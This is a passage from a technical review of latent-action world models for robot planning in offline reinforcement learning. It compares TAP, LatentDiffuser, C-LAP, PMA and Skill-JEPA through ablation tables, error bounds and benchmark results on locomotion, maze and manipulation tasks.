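TAP is also much faster than TT. TT processes every number in a time step separately, which is 14 items per step for the hopper and 71 for the hand. It needed 1.5 seconds per decision on the hopper and 32 seconds on the hand. TAP processes each time step as one item and needed at most 0.05 seconds per decision in both cases.

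This speed makes real-time control possible, but it doesn't make any prediction more accurate. Searching over a few codes can also produce better plans because the search is easier. *H-GAP* (2023) applies a similar planner to a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, where it beat established planners that had access to the true dynamics and so had no model errors to exploit. Its advantage must have come from something else, most likely an easier search.

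The benchmark scores therefore can't establish that TAP protects against model errors. The tests that change parts of TAP are better evidence because they keep the tasks and recordings the same.

### What happens when parts of TAP change

The table gives average scores over the twelve locomotion tasks.

| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TAP ($b = 0.05$, beam search) | 82.5 | |
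| Return dominates ($b = 0.00001$) | 57.6 | −30.2% |
| Probability dominates ($b = 0.5$) | 65.8 | −20.2% |
| Codes drawn from the prior, no beam search | 78.3 | −5.1% |
| Codes drawn uniformly, no beam search | 51.3 | −37.9% |
| One code per time step | 60.6 | −26.5% |
| Decoder without the current state | 21.4 | −74.1% |

With $b = 0.00001$, the threshold is so low that the search never proposes a plan with a probability below it, so the planner just maximises the predicted return. Its plans still consist of learned codes drawn from the prior, but it scored lower than plain imitation, which averaged 60.4. Jiang and colleagues explain that the planner selected some unfamiliar trajectories with high predicted returns and large prediction errors. Using learned codes and drawing them from the prior was therefore not enough to prevent bad plans.

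With $b = 0.5$, nearly every plan falls below the threshold, so the planner picks the most probable one. This amounts to imitation, and the average score of 65.8 is close to the 60.4 that ordinary imitation gets. How much the score drops depends on the recordings. On a hopper task whose recordings come from many stages of a policy's training, it fell from 87.3 to 3.0, probably because the most common behaviour in those recordings was poor. On a halfcheetah task with recordings from a single mediocre policy, it fell only from 45.0 to 42.9.

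Between these extremes, the exact threshold has little effect on the average score. For $b$ from 0.002 to 0.1, the average stayed between 80.5 and 82.8, even though the threshold for a whole five-code plan varies by a factor of about 300 million over this range. Some tasks were more sensitive. One walker task scored 49.2 at $b = 0.002$ and 64.9 at $b = 0.05$.

The version with uniform codes kept the penalty for improbable plans but drew every code with equal probability. It also had no beam search, so it is fairer to compare it with drawing directly from the prior, which scored 78.3. Uniform drawing scored 34% lower than that.

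The penalty could not make up for this, because practically every candidate is far below the threshold and the penalty can only pick out the least improbable. The threshold for five codes is $0.05^5$, or about 1 in 3.2 million. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 3.2 million of the 35 trillion sequences can reach it. A batch of 2,048 uniform draws would contain such a sequence less than once in 5,000 decisions.

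Jiang and colleagues also executed sampled plans in the simulator for one hopper task and one ant task. Plans drawn uniformly had larger prediction errors than plans drawn from the prior, but similar predicted returns, so a planner using only predicted return could not have detected the difference in error.

Using one code per time step instead of one per three raised the predicted return and the prediction error but lowered the real score, which is the pattern model exploitation would produce. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder overfits its training data when each code covers only one step. The decoder without the current state scored lowest, but it also reconstructed the recordings much less accurately, so its low score isn't clear evidence about unfamiliar actions.

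A threshold on probability doesn't help if the predicted returns are uninformative. In a very large maze, when TAP drew plans directly from the prior, the ant robot reached the goal in 22% of attempts with one set of recordings and 26% with the other. With beam search, which optimises the score harder, it succeeded in 21% and 22%. The extra optimisation didn't improve the results, though the differences are within the margin of error. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to having too little data to learn good return estimates for a maze of that size.

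### Continuous codes and planning by diffusion

Li (2023) argues in *Efficient Planning with Latent Diffusion* that a discrete set of codes can't represent small changes to a skill, such as gripping a drawer handle from below instead of from above, and that TAP's separate search requires too much computation. Li's alternative, LatentDiffuser, uses continuous codes and combines the prior and the search in a single process.

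LatentDiffuser first trains an autoencoder with a KL term so weak that it barely shapes the codes. A diffusion model then learns which sequences of codes are common. It does so by learning to remove artificial noise from the codes of recordings, and it can afterwards turn pure noise into a plausible sequence in many small steps. For planning, a further network pushes each step towards sequences with a higher predicted value. The aim is to draw sequences $c$ with probability

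$$
\pi^*(c\mid s_1)\;\propto\;\mu(c\mid s_1)\,\exp\Big(w\sum_t Q(s_t,a_t)\Big),
$$

where $\mu$ is the probability under the recorded behaviour, $Q$ is the predicted return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $w$ sets the importance of the return.

This formula has no threshold, so a large enough overestimate of value can outweigh any improbability. For example, a sequence that is 100 times less probable under $\mu$ is equally likely to be chosen if its total value is higher by $\ln 100 / w$, or about $4.6/w$. In TAP, no return within the normal range can make up for a probability far below the threshold, but probability doesn't affect the choice between plans above it.

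LatentDiffuser averaged 87.5 on nine locomotion tasks, and TAP averaged 74.8 on the same nine, a lead of 12.7 points for LatentDiffuser. Li's comparison makes the lead look like 5.0 points because it lists 82.5 for TAP, which is TAP's average over twelve tasks, including the ant. LatentDiffuser's lead was smaller on the hand, at 54.6 against 51.9, and on the ant mazes, at 78.9 against 73.7.

LatentDiffuser has a different decoder and planning method as well as different codes, so these results don't show that continuous codes are better. Diffusion-QL, which learns a policy over raw actions, scored 88.0 on the same nine locomotion tasks, so good results there don't require latent actions. Li also acknowledges that removing noise in many steps makes decisions slow, although one of the objections to TAP was the computation its planning requires.

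### A policy confined to likely codes

Constrained latent action policies (C-LAP), from *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, enforce a firm limit. C-LAP trains a policy inside a learned model instead of searching for a plan at each decision. From the policy's output $\hat u$, which lies between −1 and 1 in each dimension, and the prior's mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ for the current latent state, it computes the code

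$$
c=\mu+\epsilon\,\hat u\,\sigma.
$$

With $\epsilon = 2$, the policy can choose only codes within two standard deviations of the mean in each dimension. C-LAP adds no penalty for less likely codes within these limits.

The limits matter more because C-LAP's codes have 12 dimensions, twice as many as the walker's actions have, so the decoder doesn't exclude actions by having too few dimensions, as Mishra and colleagues' decoder did. Alles and colleagues tested C-LAP on four sets of walker recordings. When they removed the limits but kept the codes and the decoder, the returns collapsed and the value estimates became far too high. A policy over raw actions in an ordinary latent-state model scored almost zero, and its value estimates were also inflated. These results agree with the tests on TAP, even though C-LAP has a different model and trains a policy.

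The width of the limits made little difference on three of the four sets for $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 3, but performance collapsed at $\epsilon = 10$. With twelve independent dimensions, limits of 0.5 standard deviations include only about 1 in 100,000 draws from the prior. Such tight limits did little harm on those three sets, which suggests that the typical recorded behaviour was already good enough for these tasks. The width mattered more on the fourth and most varied set.

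Alles and colleagues compared C-LAP with MOPO and MOBILE, two methods that keep raw actions and penalise uncertain predictions.

| Tasks | C-LAP | MOPO | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion without expert recordings | 83.6 | 74.9 | 93.1 |
| Locomotion with expert recordings included | 89.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Ant in a maze | 69.7 | 0 | 0 |

Of C-LAP, MOPO and MOBILE, only C-LAP solved the mazes. MOBILE did better on locomotion but needed three times as many training steps. The value estimates of MOPO and MOBILE on the walker were low, so overestimation doesn't seem to explain their weaker results there. On tasks with camera images, C-LAP averaged 58.8, compared with 31.5 for the better of two methods that penalise uncertainty in a latent-state model.

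Part of C-LAP's success comes from imitation. With expert recordings, even an untrained policy scores well because the decoder turns almost any permitted code into expert-like actions. This initial advantage is smaller with varied recordings. Alles and colleagues left out recordings of purely random actions because a model of likely actions has little to learn from them.

C-LAP also needs recordings that include the actions. When only 5% of the recordings included them, its average score on another set of locomotion tasks fell from 63.3 to 45.9. Alles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories*, raised the average to 62.4 by inferring codes for the other 95% from the changes between observations.

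Codes inferred from such changes are just as unreliable when a policy chooses them freely. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) took codes that worked in one state of a cube-moving task and searched for actions that would produce the same codes in other states. The search found no action close enough in 73% of cases. A code can therefore be common across the recordings but impossible to carry out in the current state.

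Ki and colleagues also prove that a policy's return in the model matches its return in the real environment under three conditions. The policy must use only pairs of state and code that occur in the recordings, each pair must correspond to a single next state, and the environment must be deterministic. For each pair, the decoder can then choose a recorded action that led from the state to that next state, and because the environment is deterministic, the action will lead there again.

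### Random environments and fine control

If the environment is partly random, repeating a recorded action may not repeat its result. TAP's encoder receives the whole trajectory, including the rewards, so a code can come to represent a lucky outcome. The planner may then choose that code even though the robot can't bring the outcome about, as with the ball that rolls left or right at random. Jiang and colleagues tested TAP only in deterministic environments and left open whether it could handle random ones.

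Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, tested this on hoppers and walkers subject to random forces. TAP averaged 52.5 and TT averaged 46.3. CQL, which has no dynamics model, averaged 61.5, and their own planner, L-MAP, averaged 68.6. L-MAP leaves out the return when it assigns a code, so that luck affects the choice less. It also uses a tree search that samples several possible outcomes for each code and averages their returns.

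Randomness does not fully explain TAP's low score. On the same two robots without random forces, TAP averages 77.5 in Luo and colleagues' tests and L-MAP averages 90.3. With random forces, TAP's score is 25 points lower, CQL's about 25, L-MAP's about 22 and TT's 41. This comparison is rough, because the random tasks come with their own recordings and even an ideal policy might score lower on them. But it suggests that most of L-MAP's lead over TAP has causes other than randomness. Luo and colleagues argue that averaging also helps in deterministic environments, because one code can stand for several movements.

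Strong random forces reduced TAP's score much more on the hopper than on the walker. With recordings of mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, the score fell from 85.6 to 37.3 on the hopper and from 105.3 to 91.1 on the walker. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, I-TAP, that also uses the recent history to infer how strong the forces are. On the hopper, I-TAP scored 111.7 without random forces and 82.9 with strong ones. However, it trained on recordings from all levels of randomness together, which probably gave it an advantage.

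Codes also limit fine control, because TAP has only 512 options for each three-step movement from a given state. I-TAP describes each movement with several codes. The first gives a rough version, and each further code corrects part of the remaining error. On the hand with expert recordings, I-TAP's average score rose from 113.4 with one code per movement to 119.5 with three, and using five did not improve it further. TAP scored 116.5 on the same tasks, so using a single code seems to lose little precision there.

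The decoder causes another loss of control. An ordinary dynamics model can predict the result of any sequence of raw actions, such as one that a human operator suggests. To do the same, TAP would first have to find codes that decode to nearly the same actions, and such codes may not exist.

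## Allowing only actions with predictable outcomes

The decoders described so far learn which actions are common in recordings, but a planner needs actions whose outcomes its model predicts correctly. For example, a quadruped driven by random commands spends much of its time tumbling. A decoder trained on recordings of this will reproduce the tumbling, even though it is very hard to predict how a tumbling robot lands. But a slow sidestep may be easy to predict even if no recording contains one.

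*Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (Park and Levine, 2023) introduces PMA, which learns codes that decode only to actions whose outcomes a network can learn to predict. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of an environment by its states, actions and transitions.) PMA learns these codes from a robot's practice in a simulator, not from recordings. The robot first moves around without a task for up to 40 million time steps, and the finished codes can then be used for any later task. PMA needs this practice because the only way to find out whether an untried action is predictable is to try it.

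"Predictable" here means easy to model. Park and Levine define the unpredictability of an environment as the lowest average error that any network of a given kind could reach, so a simulator without randomness can still be unpredictable. When a robot's foot hits the ground, a small difference in angle may determine whether the robot stays upright, and a network of limited size can't capture every such case.

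### Three parts and three goals

PMA has an action decoder, a latent dynamics model and an exploration policy. The decoder turns the current state $s$ and a code $c$ into a single raw action. The dynamics model predicts the next state $s'$ directly from the state and the code. The exploration policy chooses the codes during practice, and in the experiments it draws a new random code at every step.

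Each code has as many dimensions as a raw action, so the decoder has to learn which actions to leave out. Park and Levine train it with reinforcement learning to maximise

$$
\underbrace{-H(S'\mid S,C)}_{\text{predictable outcomes}}\;+\;\underbrace{H(S'\mid S)}_{\text{distinct outcomes}}\;+\;\underbrace{H(\Theta\mid\mathcal D,C)-H(\Theta\mid\mathcal D,C,S')}_{\text{coverage}}.
$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $\Theta$ stands for the dynamics model's parameters and $\mathcal D$ for the data so far. The first term is high when the state and the code leave little doubt about the next state. Standing still would satisfy it perfectly, which is why the second term rewards variety across codes. Suppose there are four codes and four possible next states. In bits, the first two terms come to:

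| What the four codes do | Predictable | Distinct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leave the robot standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each leads to any of the four states at random | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each leads to its own state | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Four codes that each move the robot a centimetre in a different direction would also score two bits. The third term therefore rewards the transitions from which the dynamics model would learn the most, which pushes the robot into states it hasn't visited.

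Nobody can compute these terms exactly, so Park and Levine approximate them with a reward for each step:

$$
r=\ln \hat p(s'\mid s,c)-\ln\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\hat p(s'\mid s,c_i)+\beta\,V(s,c).
$$

The first two parts compare how probable the actual next state was under the chosen code with how probable it was, on average, under $L = 100$ random codes. If the model gives that state a density of 10 under the chosen code and an average of 0.1 under the random codes, the two parts sum to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If the state is equally probable under every code, their sum is zero. The last part, $V$, measures how much five networks trained on the same data disagree. This disagreement tends to be large in unfamiliar states.

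Seeking novelty conflicts with seeking predictability, because the networks can't yet predict new states. The hope is that this conflict is temporary. As data accumulate, the networks' predictions should converge for transitions they can learn, which shrinks the bonus. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between novelty and predictability. Park and Levine used 0.03 for most bodies but 5 for the walker and 50 for the hopper, and they list the need to tune $\beta$ as a limitation of the method.

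Reinforcement learning matters here because it maximises the sum of future rewards. An action may have a perfectly predictable result at the next step and still make the robot fall half a second later. The decoder learns to avoid such actions because the fall reduces later rewards. In the pendulum task, where a cart balances a pole, most of the learned codes moved the cart in different directions while keeping the pole up, even when a fallen pole did not end the episode.

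The first two terms of the objective come from an earlier method, Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that DADS looks for skills that lead to different future states and whose effects are easy to predict from the current state. DADS has no coverage term and keeps the same code for a long stretch of movement. PMA can change the code at every step, which gives its planner much finer control.

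### When the restriction pays

Excluding actions has a cost, as the earlier bound with its separate term for excluded plans showed. Park and Levine prove a similar result for policies. Take any policy $\pi$ over raw actions, and let $\pi_c$ be the policy over codes that imitates its outcomes as closely as the decoder allows. If $J(\pi)$ is the real return of $\pi$, $\hat J(\pi_c)$ the return that the latent model predicts for the imitation, and $R$ the largest possible reward in absolute value, then

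$$
|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_c)|\;\le\;\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(2\gamma\,\epsilon_a+2\gamma\,\epsilon'_m+4\,\epsilon'_\pi\big).
$$

The abstraction loss $\epsilon_a$ measures how far the outcomes of $\pi$ are from the nearest outcomes the codes can produce. The model error $\epsilon'_m$ is the latent model's average error on the practice data, and $\epsilon'_\pi$ measures how much $\pi_c$'s choice of codes differs from the robot's choice during practice. All three are average distances between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

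For an ordinary model over raw actions, which Park and Levine call a classic model, the bracket contains only $2\gamma\epsilon_m + 4\epsilon_\pi$. If the policies depart equally far from practice in both cases, PMA has the tighter bound when

$$
\epsilon_m-\epsilon'_m>\epsilon_a .
$$

Restricting the planner to latent actions helps only if it reduces model error by more than the abstraction loss, which is the loss from excluded behaviour. Suppose the classic model has an error of 0.10, the latent model has an error of 0.02, and the abstraction loss is 0.03. The restriction then helps, because it removes 0.08 of error and adds a loss of 0.03. If the task requires leaps that the codes can't reproduce, and the abstraction loss is 0.20, the loss outweighs the reduction in error.

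The abstraction loss covers only the situations that $\pi$ gets into. If the task is to walk forward, excluding the many ways of landing on one's back therefore adds nothing to the loss. Park and Levine give the example of driving, where most trips don't require knowing the different ways to wreck the car.

The size of the bound means little in practice. With the discount used in the experiments, $\gamma = 0.995$, the factor in front of the bracket is $40{,}000R$, while two returns can differ by at most $400R$. Even with $\epsilon'_\pi = 0$, the bound exceeds this maximum difference once $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon'_m$ together exceed about half a percent. Nor does a tighter bound prove that a method performs better. The condition is still a sensible way to think about the trade-off, but a designer can't check it in advance, because $\epsilon_a$ depends on the task and PMA fixes its codes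 before the task is known.

### Thirteen tasks on seven bodies

Park and Levine tested PMA on seven simulated bodies: the halfcheetah, ant, hopper and walker, two pendulums on carts and a reaching arm. They defined 13 tasks, such as running east or hopping upwards, and ran every experiment with eight random seeds. They compared PMA with DADS and with three classic models trained on data from random actions or from one of two novelty-seeking exploration methods. None of the methods received a task reward during practice.

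Every planner also received a penalty for predictions on which several networks disagreed. Park and Levine tuned the penalty's weight separately for each method and task, so PMA's advantage doesn't come from comparing it with planners that lacked a tuned penalty. The planner was MPPI, with ten rounds of 256 candidates over a horizon of 15 steps. The robot executed one action and then planned again.

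PMA did best on most of the tasks. Its lead was clearest on the ant, where no other method succeeded. With classic models, wrong predictions often ended with the ant flipping over.

In a harder test, Park and Levine trained a policy entirely inside each model, over imagined episodes of up to 200 steps, and compared the return the model predicted with the return the policy earned in the simulator. The classic models predicted returns that the policies did not achieve. For PMA, the drop was generally modest. DADS also had a small drop because it predicted its own repertoire accurately, but its real returns were far below PMA's. Park and Levine attribute this to its limited coverage, meaning that the repertoire was too small.

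On the hopper and the walker, the classic models failed with MPPI but succeeded with a more elaborate method that trained a policy on imagined episodes, most of them shorter than the full 200 steps. PMA reached similar results with MPPI alone. So the classic models contained enough information to make these two bodies move, but MPPI couldn't use it.

### Can a better model make the restriction unnecessary?

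PMA had the lowest prediction error of the five methods on the halfcheetah and the ant, partly because its model never has to predict the outcomes of actions that the decoder leaves out. Park and Levine also tested whether a larger network could bring a classic model's error down to the same level. They trained networks with two hidden layers on random actions and widened the layers from 256 to 2,048 units. Considerable error remained at every size, even though the simulator is deterministic.

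They call this error virtually irreducible, but they tested only different sizes of one simple type of network. *Robotic World Model* (2025) presented a different architecture and training method, designed for accurate long-horizon predictions. Its models of a real quadruped, the ANYmal D, and a humanoid, the Unitree G1, take ordinary joint commands and were good enough to train controllers that ran on the physical robots with little loss of performance. Legged robots evidently don't always need a restricted action space.

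This success may not extend to the chaotic movements that PMA excludes. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the one recording released with the quadruped model and found 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground with no falls. The full training set was far larger, but if it was similar, the choice of data had already limited the model mostly to the predictable part of the robot's behaviour.

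Singh's results also raise a question about the reasoning behind PMA, which assumes that lower model error leads to better control. He fine-tuned 18 copies of the released quadruped model on data from a physics simulation he built. All 18 predicted that simulation better than the original model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but when he trained walking policies inside them, 13 produced policies that failed. The audit covers one robot with one gait, entirely in simulation, and doesn't change the action space, so it doesn't contradict PMA's results. It does mean that PMA's low prediction error is weaker evidence than its returns on actual tasks.

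Predictability one step ahead can also be misleading. In the same audit, models trained to predict only the next state predicted one step more accurately than models trained on their own longer predictions, but their errors were 2.6 times as large after two seconds of simulated time. PMA also measures predictability one step at a time. Its reinforcement learning adds up this measure over a whole episode, which discourages movements that become unpredictable later, but during training the model still predicts each step from the true previous state. The 200-step test suggests that this was good enough for the bodies that Park and Levine used.

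### Better data or a better search variable?

PMA collects unusual data, because the robot avoids chaotic movements during practice, and it also has the planner search over codes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Park and Levine trained a classic model on PMA's data, then planned over raw actions with MPPI and the disagreement penalty.

On the halfcheetah this worked as well as PMA, so the choice of data explains the whole benefit there. The planner needed the codes in the other environments tested, where either the body can get into a state it can't recover from, such as an ant on its back, or the episode ends when the body falls.

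Park and Levine explain the difference by how far ahead each safeguard accounts for consequences. The penalty makes the planner avoid doubtful predictions within its 15-step horizon, but an action that seems harmless over those 15 steps may still make the robot lose its balance later. The decoder has learned from whole training episodes which actions lead to a fall, and it doesn't output them. Such mistakes matter less on the halfcheetah, whose episodes never end early.

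This isolates the effect of searching over codes better than TAP's benchmark scores do, because a plan over codes here has exactly as many numbers as a plan over raw actions.

But the test doesn't show that predictability is a better criterion than likelihood. By the end of practice, the actions that PMA's decoder produces are also the common ones in PMA's own data, so a variational autoencoder trained on those data might have restricted the planner just as well. Park and Levine did not try this, so predictability's advantage over likelihood may lie mainly in the data it leads the robot to collect.

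### Codes that lead out of the familiar states

Park and Levine concede that, although they train every transition to be predictable, a planner may still find "adversarial" codes that take the robot out of familiar states. During training the robot draws a new random code at every step, whereas a planner can choose the same code fifteen times in a row. As with the quadruped's ten left turns, such a plan may end in a state that neither the decoder nor the dynamics model was trained on.

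This is why the planner with codes also uses the disagreement penalty. Without it, performance changed little on the halfcheetah but became worse and less stable on the more complex bodies. Removing the coverage term from the practice phase had a similar effect. PMA's results therefore come from both the codes and the penalty. The best penalty weight was zero on only two of the 13 tasks, the reaching arm and one double pendulum task.

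### Useful actions with unpredictable outcomes

PMA should do badly when the best behaviour passes through states that are hard to predict. Suppose a robot has to knock over a pile of blocks. No model can predict where each block will land, but the task doesn't depend on that. PMA's objective still discourages the decoder from producing the push, because it doesn't distinguish the details of the outcome that will matter later from those that won't. A decoder trained on recordings of people knocking over blocks would not have this problem.

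Training for predictability can also discard information a task needs when networks learn to describe states instead of actions. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested encoders in small environments where one feature always determined the reward but took a random value at every step. A JEPA encoder, trained to make its latent states predictable, kept this feature only when the experimenters made the feature more predictable. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input kept it throughout.

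Park and Levine suggest using a method without a dynamics model for the unpredictable parts of a task. They leave open how PMA could learn from existing recordings and how it would handle camera images.

### Other ways to choose the planner's actions

More recent systems also plan with models of high-level actions, but they obtain those actions differently. *LUCID* (2026) keeps a humanoid's low-level controller fixed and learns a model of what happens when the controller carries out a skill. It then trains a high-level policy on imagined sequences of skills. A reliable controller may make these outcomes easier to predict, but PMA explicitly trains its decoder to make outcomes predictable. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) rewards predictable action sequences rather than predictable outcomes.

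In *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026), the planner chooses points in the camera image where a person's pelvis, head and two hands should go next. A network trained on recordings of human motion turns these four points into eight steps of joint movements, and an unchanged world model predicts the resulting view. The planner has to find only eight numbers for all eight steps, while a search over joint movements needs 48 for each step.

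The average joint error from the goal pose was 3.8 times smaller for movements found in this way. Some of this gain must come from the smaller search, because the planner drew only 64 candidates per round for at most six rounds, which is very few for searching over hundreds of joint values. Wang and colleagues calculated the final pose from the chosen movements without a robot or a physics simulation, so the test can't show whether a body could carry them out. The network that produces the movements learns what people usually do, so it restricts the planner to likely movements.

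The two criteria can also be combined. Couso Coddou and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on recorded action chunks jointly with the dynamics model, and the prediction error helps shape the codes. This can lead the encoder to represent a chunk in a form that makes its outcome easier to predict. But the reconstruction term requires the codes to reproduce the recorded actions, so the planner can still choose a movement that is common in the recordings even if its outcome is hard to predict.

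## Matching latent actions to the planner's first candidates

Many of the systems described so far change more than the action space. TAP also replaces the dynamics model, for example, and PMA gathers its own data. Couso Coddou and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They kept the planner, the recordings, and the encoder and predictor architectures the same, and changed only how the world model and the planner represent each chunk of four actions. One version uses the four raw actions, and the other, Skill-JEPA, uses a code for them. On four standard tasks with goals 80 steps away, the planner succeeded in 42% of episodes with raw actions and 62% with codes.

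### Why a Gaussian fits recorded actions badly

CEM starts from a standard Gaussian, so developers often standardise the raw actions by shifting and rescaling each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all the recordings. The Gaussian then has the right centre and spread on average, but it doesn't capture which commands occur together or in which state.

Suppose one knee of the quadruped always receives a command near +1 when the leg is behind the body and near −1 when it is in front. Over all the recordings, these commands have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation is most likely to produce commands near 0, which occur in neither pose, and half of its draws have the wrong sign for the current pose. Each chunk for this robot contains 32 such commands.

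The predictor was trained only on coordinated commands, so its predictions for most of the first candidates are unreliable. Couso Coddou and colleagues learn codes in which the recorded behaviour in every state should follow the same standard Gaussian, so the planner can stay as it is. Other options would be to retrain the predictor on the planner's candidates or to give the planner a different Gaussian in each state.

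### How Skill-JEPA learns and uses its codes

The encoder takes a chunk $a$ of four recorded actions and the latent state $z_t$ in which it starts, and returns a Gaussian $q(c \mid a, z_t)$ over codes. The decoder $\hat a(c, z_t)$ turns a code back into four actions. The predictor $g(z_t, c)$ estimates the latent state four steps later directly from the code. Training minimises the average over the recordings of

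$$
\underbrace{\|g(z_t,c)-z_{t+4}\|^2}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\|\hat a(c,z_t)-a\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid a,z_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)}_{\text{match to the planner}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}},
$$

where $c$ is a draw from $q$. The last term comes from the underlying world model and stops the latent states from collapsing. In the experiments, $\beta$ is 0.01.

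Unlike C-LAP's prior, this one is the same in every state. The encoder and decoder depend on the state instead, so the same code can decode to a push with the left legs in one pose and a push with the right legs in another.

The codes contain half as many numbers as the chunks, 16 instead of 32 for the quadruped, so most raw chunks have no code that decodes to them. The encoder receives no information about what happened after the chunk, so a code can't come to represent a lucky outcome the way it can in TAP.

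Planning works as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Run CEM over sequences of codes, starting from the standard Gaussian and applying the predictor once per code.
3. Decode the first code in the current latent state, and each later code in the latent state that the predictor expects by then.
4. Execute the whole plan. If the goal is still out of reach, plan once more.

Skill-JEPA does not use its decoder when scoring candidates. Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, feed decoded actions to their dynamics model. So does *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026), whose planner searches over a policy's noise input. Skill-JEPA's predictor learns what followed the recorded chunk, but the robot executes the decoder's approximation of that chunk. If the approximation is poor, the outcome can differ from the prediction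 even for a familiar code.

The encoder also ignores the order of the four actions. Two steps left and then two steps right get the same code as the reverse, and the decoder has to infer the order from the state. In a test with one training seed, Couso Coddou and colleagues gave the encoder the order, and success on a two-joint reaching task fell from 67% to 13% at 80 steps. When they also stopped the reconstruction term from shaping the codes, success returned to 66% on that task but fell on the other three. The benefit of codes can evidently depend on network details that have little to do with the planner.

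### A bound on the error of the first candidates

Let $e(s,c)$ be the average distance between the latent state that the predictor expects for code $c$ in state $s$ and the one that the robot reaches by executing the decoded chunk. By the triangle inequality, the predicted distance to the goal can be wrong by at most $e(s,c)$. Let $q_s$ be the distribution of the encoder's codes for the chunks recorded in state $s$, and $\pi_0$ the planner's starting distribution. The error has a maximum $B$, because the networks' outputs have bounded size. Proposition 1 is

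$$
\mathbb E_{c\sim\pi_0}[e(s,c)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{c\sim q_s}[e(s,c)]+B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\pi_0)} .
$$

The average error on the first candidates is thus at most the average error on familiar codes plus a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions.

The proof uses the total variation between $q_s$ and $\pi_0$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of codes. Going from $q_s$ to $\pi_0$ moves that much probability to other codes, where the error can be higher by at most $B$, so the average error rises by at most $B$ times the total variation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the total variation to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

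According to the first lemma of You and colleagues, the model's average error on the data does not limit its error on candidates outside the data's support. The proposition avoids this problem only by assuming a maximum error.

Couso Coddou and colleagues measured the mismatch for LeWorldModel on Cube, a cube-moving task. When the codes were trained without the KL term, the mismatch was 12.55 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The penalty is then $B\sqrt{12.55/2} \approx 2.5B$, which is uninformative because no error can exceed $B$. With the KL term, the mismatch was 0.00083 nats and the penalty would be about $0.02B$. The bound is useful only when the mismatch is below 2 nats, but without the KL term the mismatch was between 3.5 and 12.6 nats on all four tasks they tested.

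However, the proposition concerns the mismatch in a single state, while these figures come from codes pooled over all states. Couso Coddou and colleagues fitted one Gaussian with independent dimensions to the whole pool and compared it with the planner's. This comparison can miss a large mismatch. Suppose each number in the code has standard deviation 0.6 in every state, with mean 0.8 in half the states and −0.8 in the other half. The pooled numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the measured mismatch is zero. The mismatch within each state, though, is 0.51 nats per number. For a code of ten numbers, as on Cube, the total is 5.1 nats, which gives a penalty of $1.6B$. Standardised raw actions would also pass the pooled test, yet planning over them works poorly.

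A corollary connects the mismatch in single states to training. Let $\mathcal K$ be the average of the KL term over the recordings. Then

$$
\mathcal K=\underbrace{\mathbb E_s\big[I(c;a\mid s)\big]}_{\text{information about the chunk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))\big]}_{\text{mismatch in single states}} .
$$

The information $I$ that a code carries about its chunk can't be negative, so lowering $\mathcal K$ lowers an upper limit on the average mismatch. But useful codes must carry some information. If they distinguish eight equally common chunks in each state, $I$ is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ nats, and the guarantee computed from $\mathcal K$ exceeds $B$ even if the mismatch is zero. Couso Coddou and colleagues say they intend the bound to identify what training should control, not to be tight.

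The bound also limits only the average error, while the planner picks the candidate with the best score. An average error of $0.02B$ would still allow 12 of 300 candidates to be wrong by half the maximum. The bound also doesn't cover later rounds of the search or errors that build up over several codes, and a plan for a goal 80 steps away has 20 codes.

### Results on five simulated tasks

The experiments cover three world models, LeWorldModel, PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model) and SMWM (Sensori-Motor World Model), which differ in how they prevent collapse. For each combination of model, task and distance, Couso Coddou and colleagues trained three seeds and ran 100 episodes per seed. CEM ran for 30 rounds, drawing 300 candidates and keeping 30 in each round. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models.

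| Task | 20 steps: raw actions | 20 steps: codes | 80 steps: raw actions | 80 steps: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 80 | 98 | 51 | 82 |
| PushT | 88 | 91 | 7 | 25 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 83 | 83 | 64 | 63 |
| TwoRoom | 95 | 94 | 44 | 79 |
| Average | 87 | 92 | 42 | 62 |

The advantage of codes over raw actions grew from 5 points at 20 steps to 20 points at 80 steps. Codes made no difference on Reacher, where success with raw actions also fell least with distance.

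The fifth task, AntMaze, has the quadruped cross one to four cells of a maze:

| Distance in cells | Raw actions | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 38 |
| 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |

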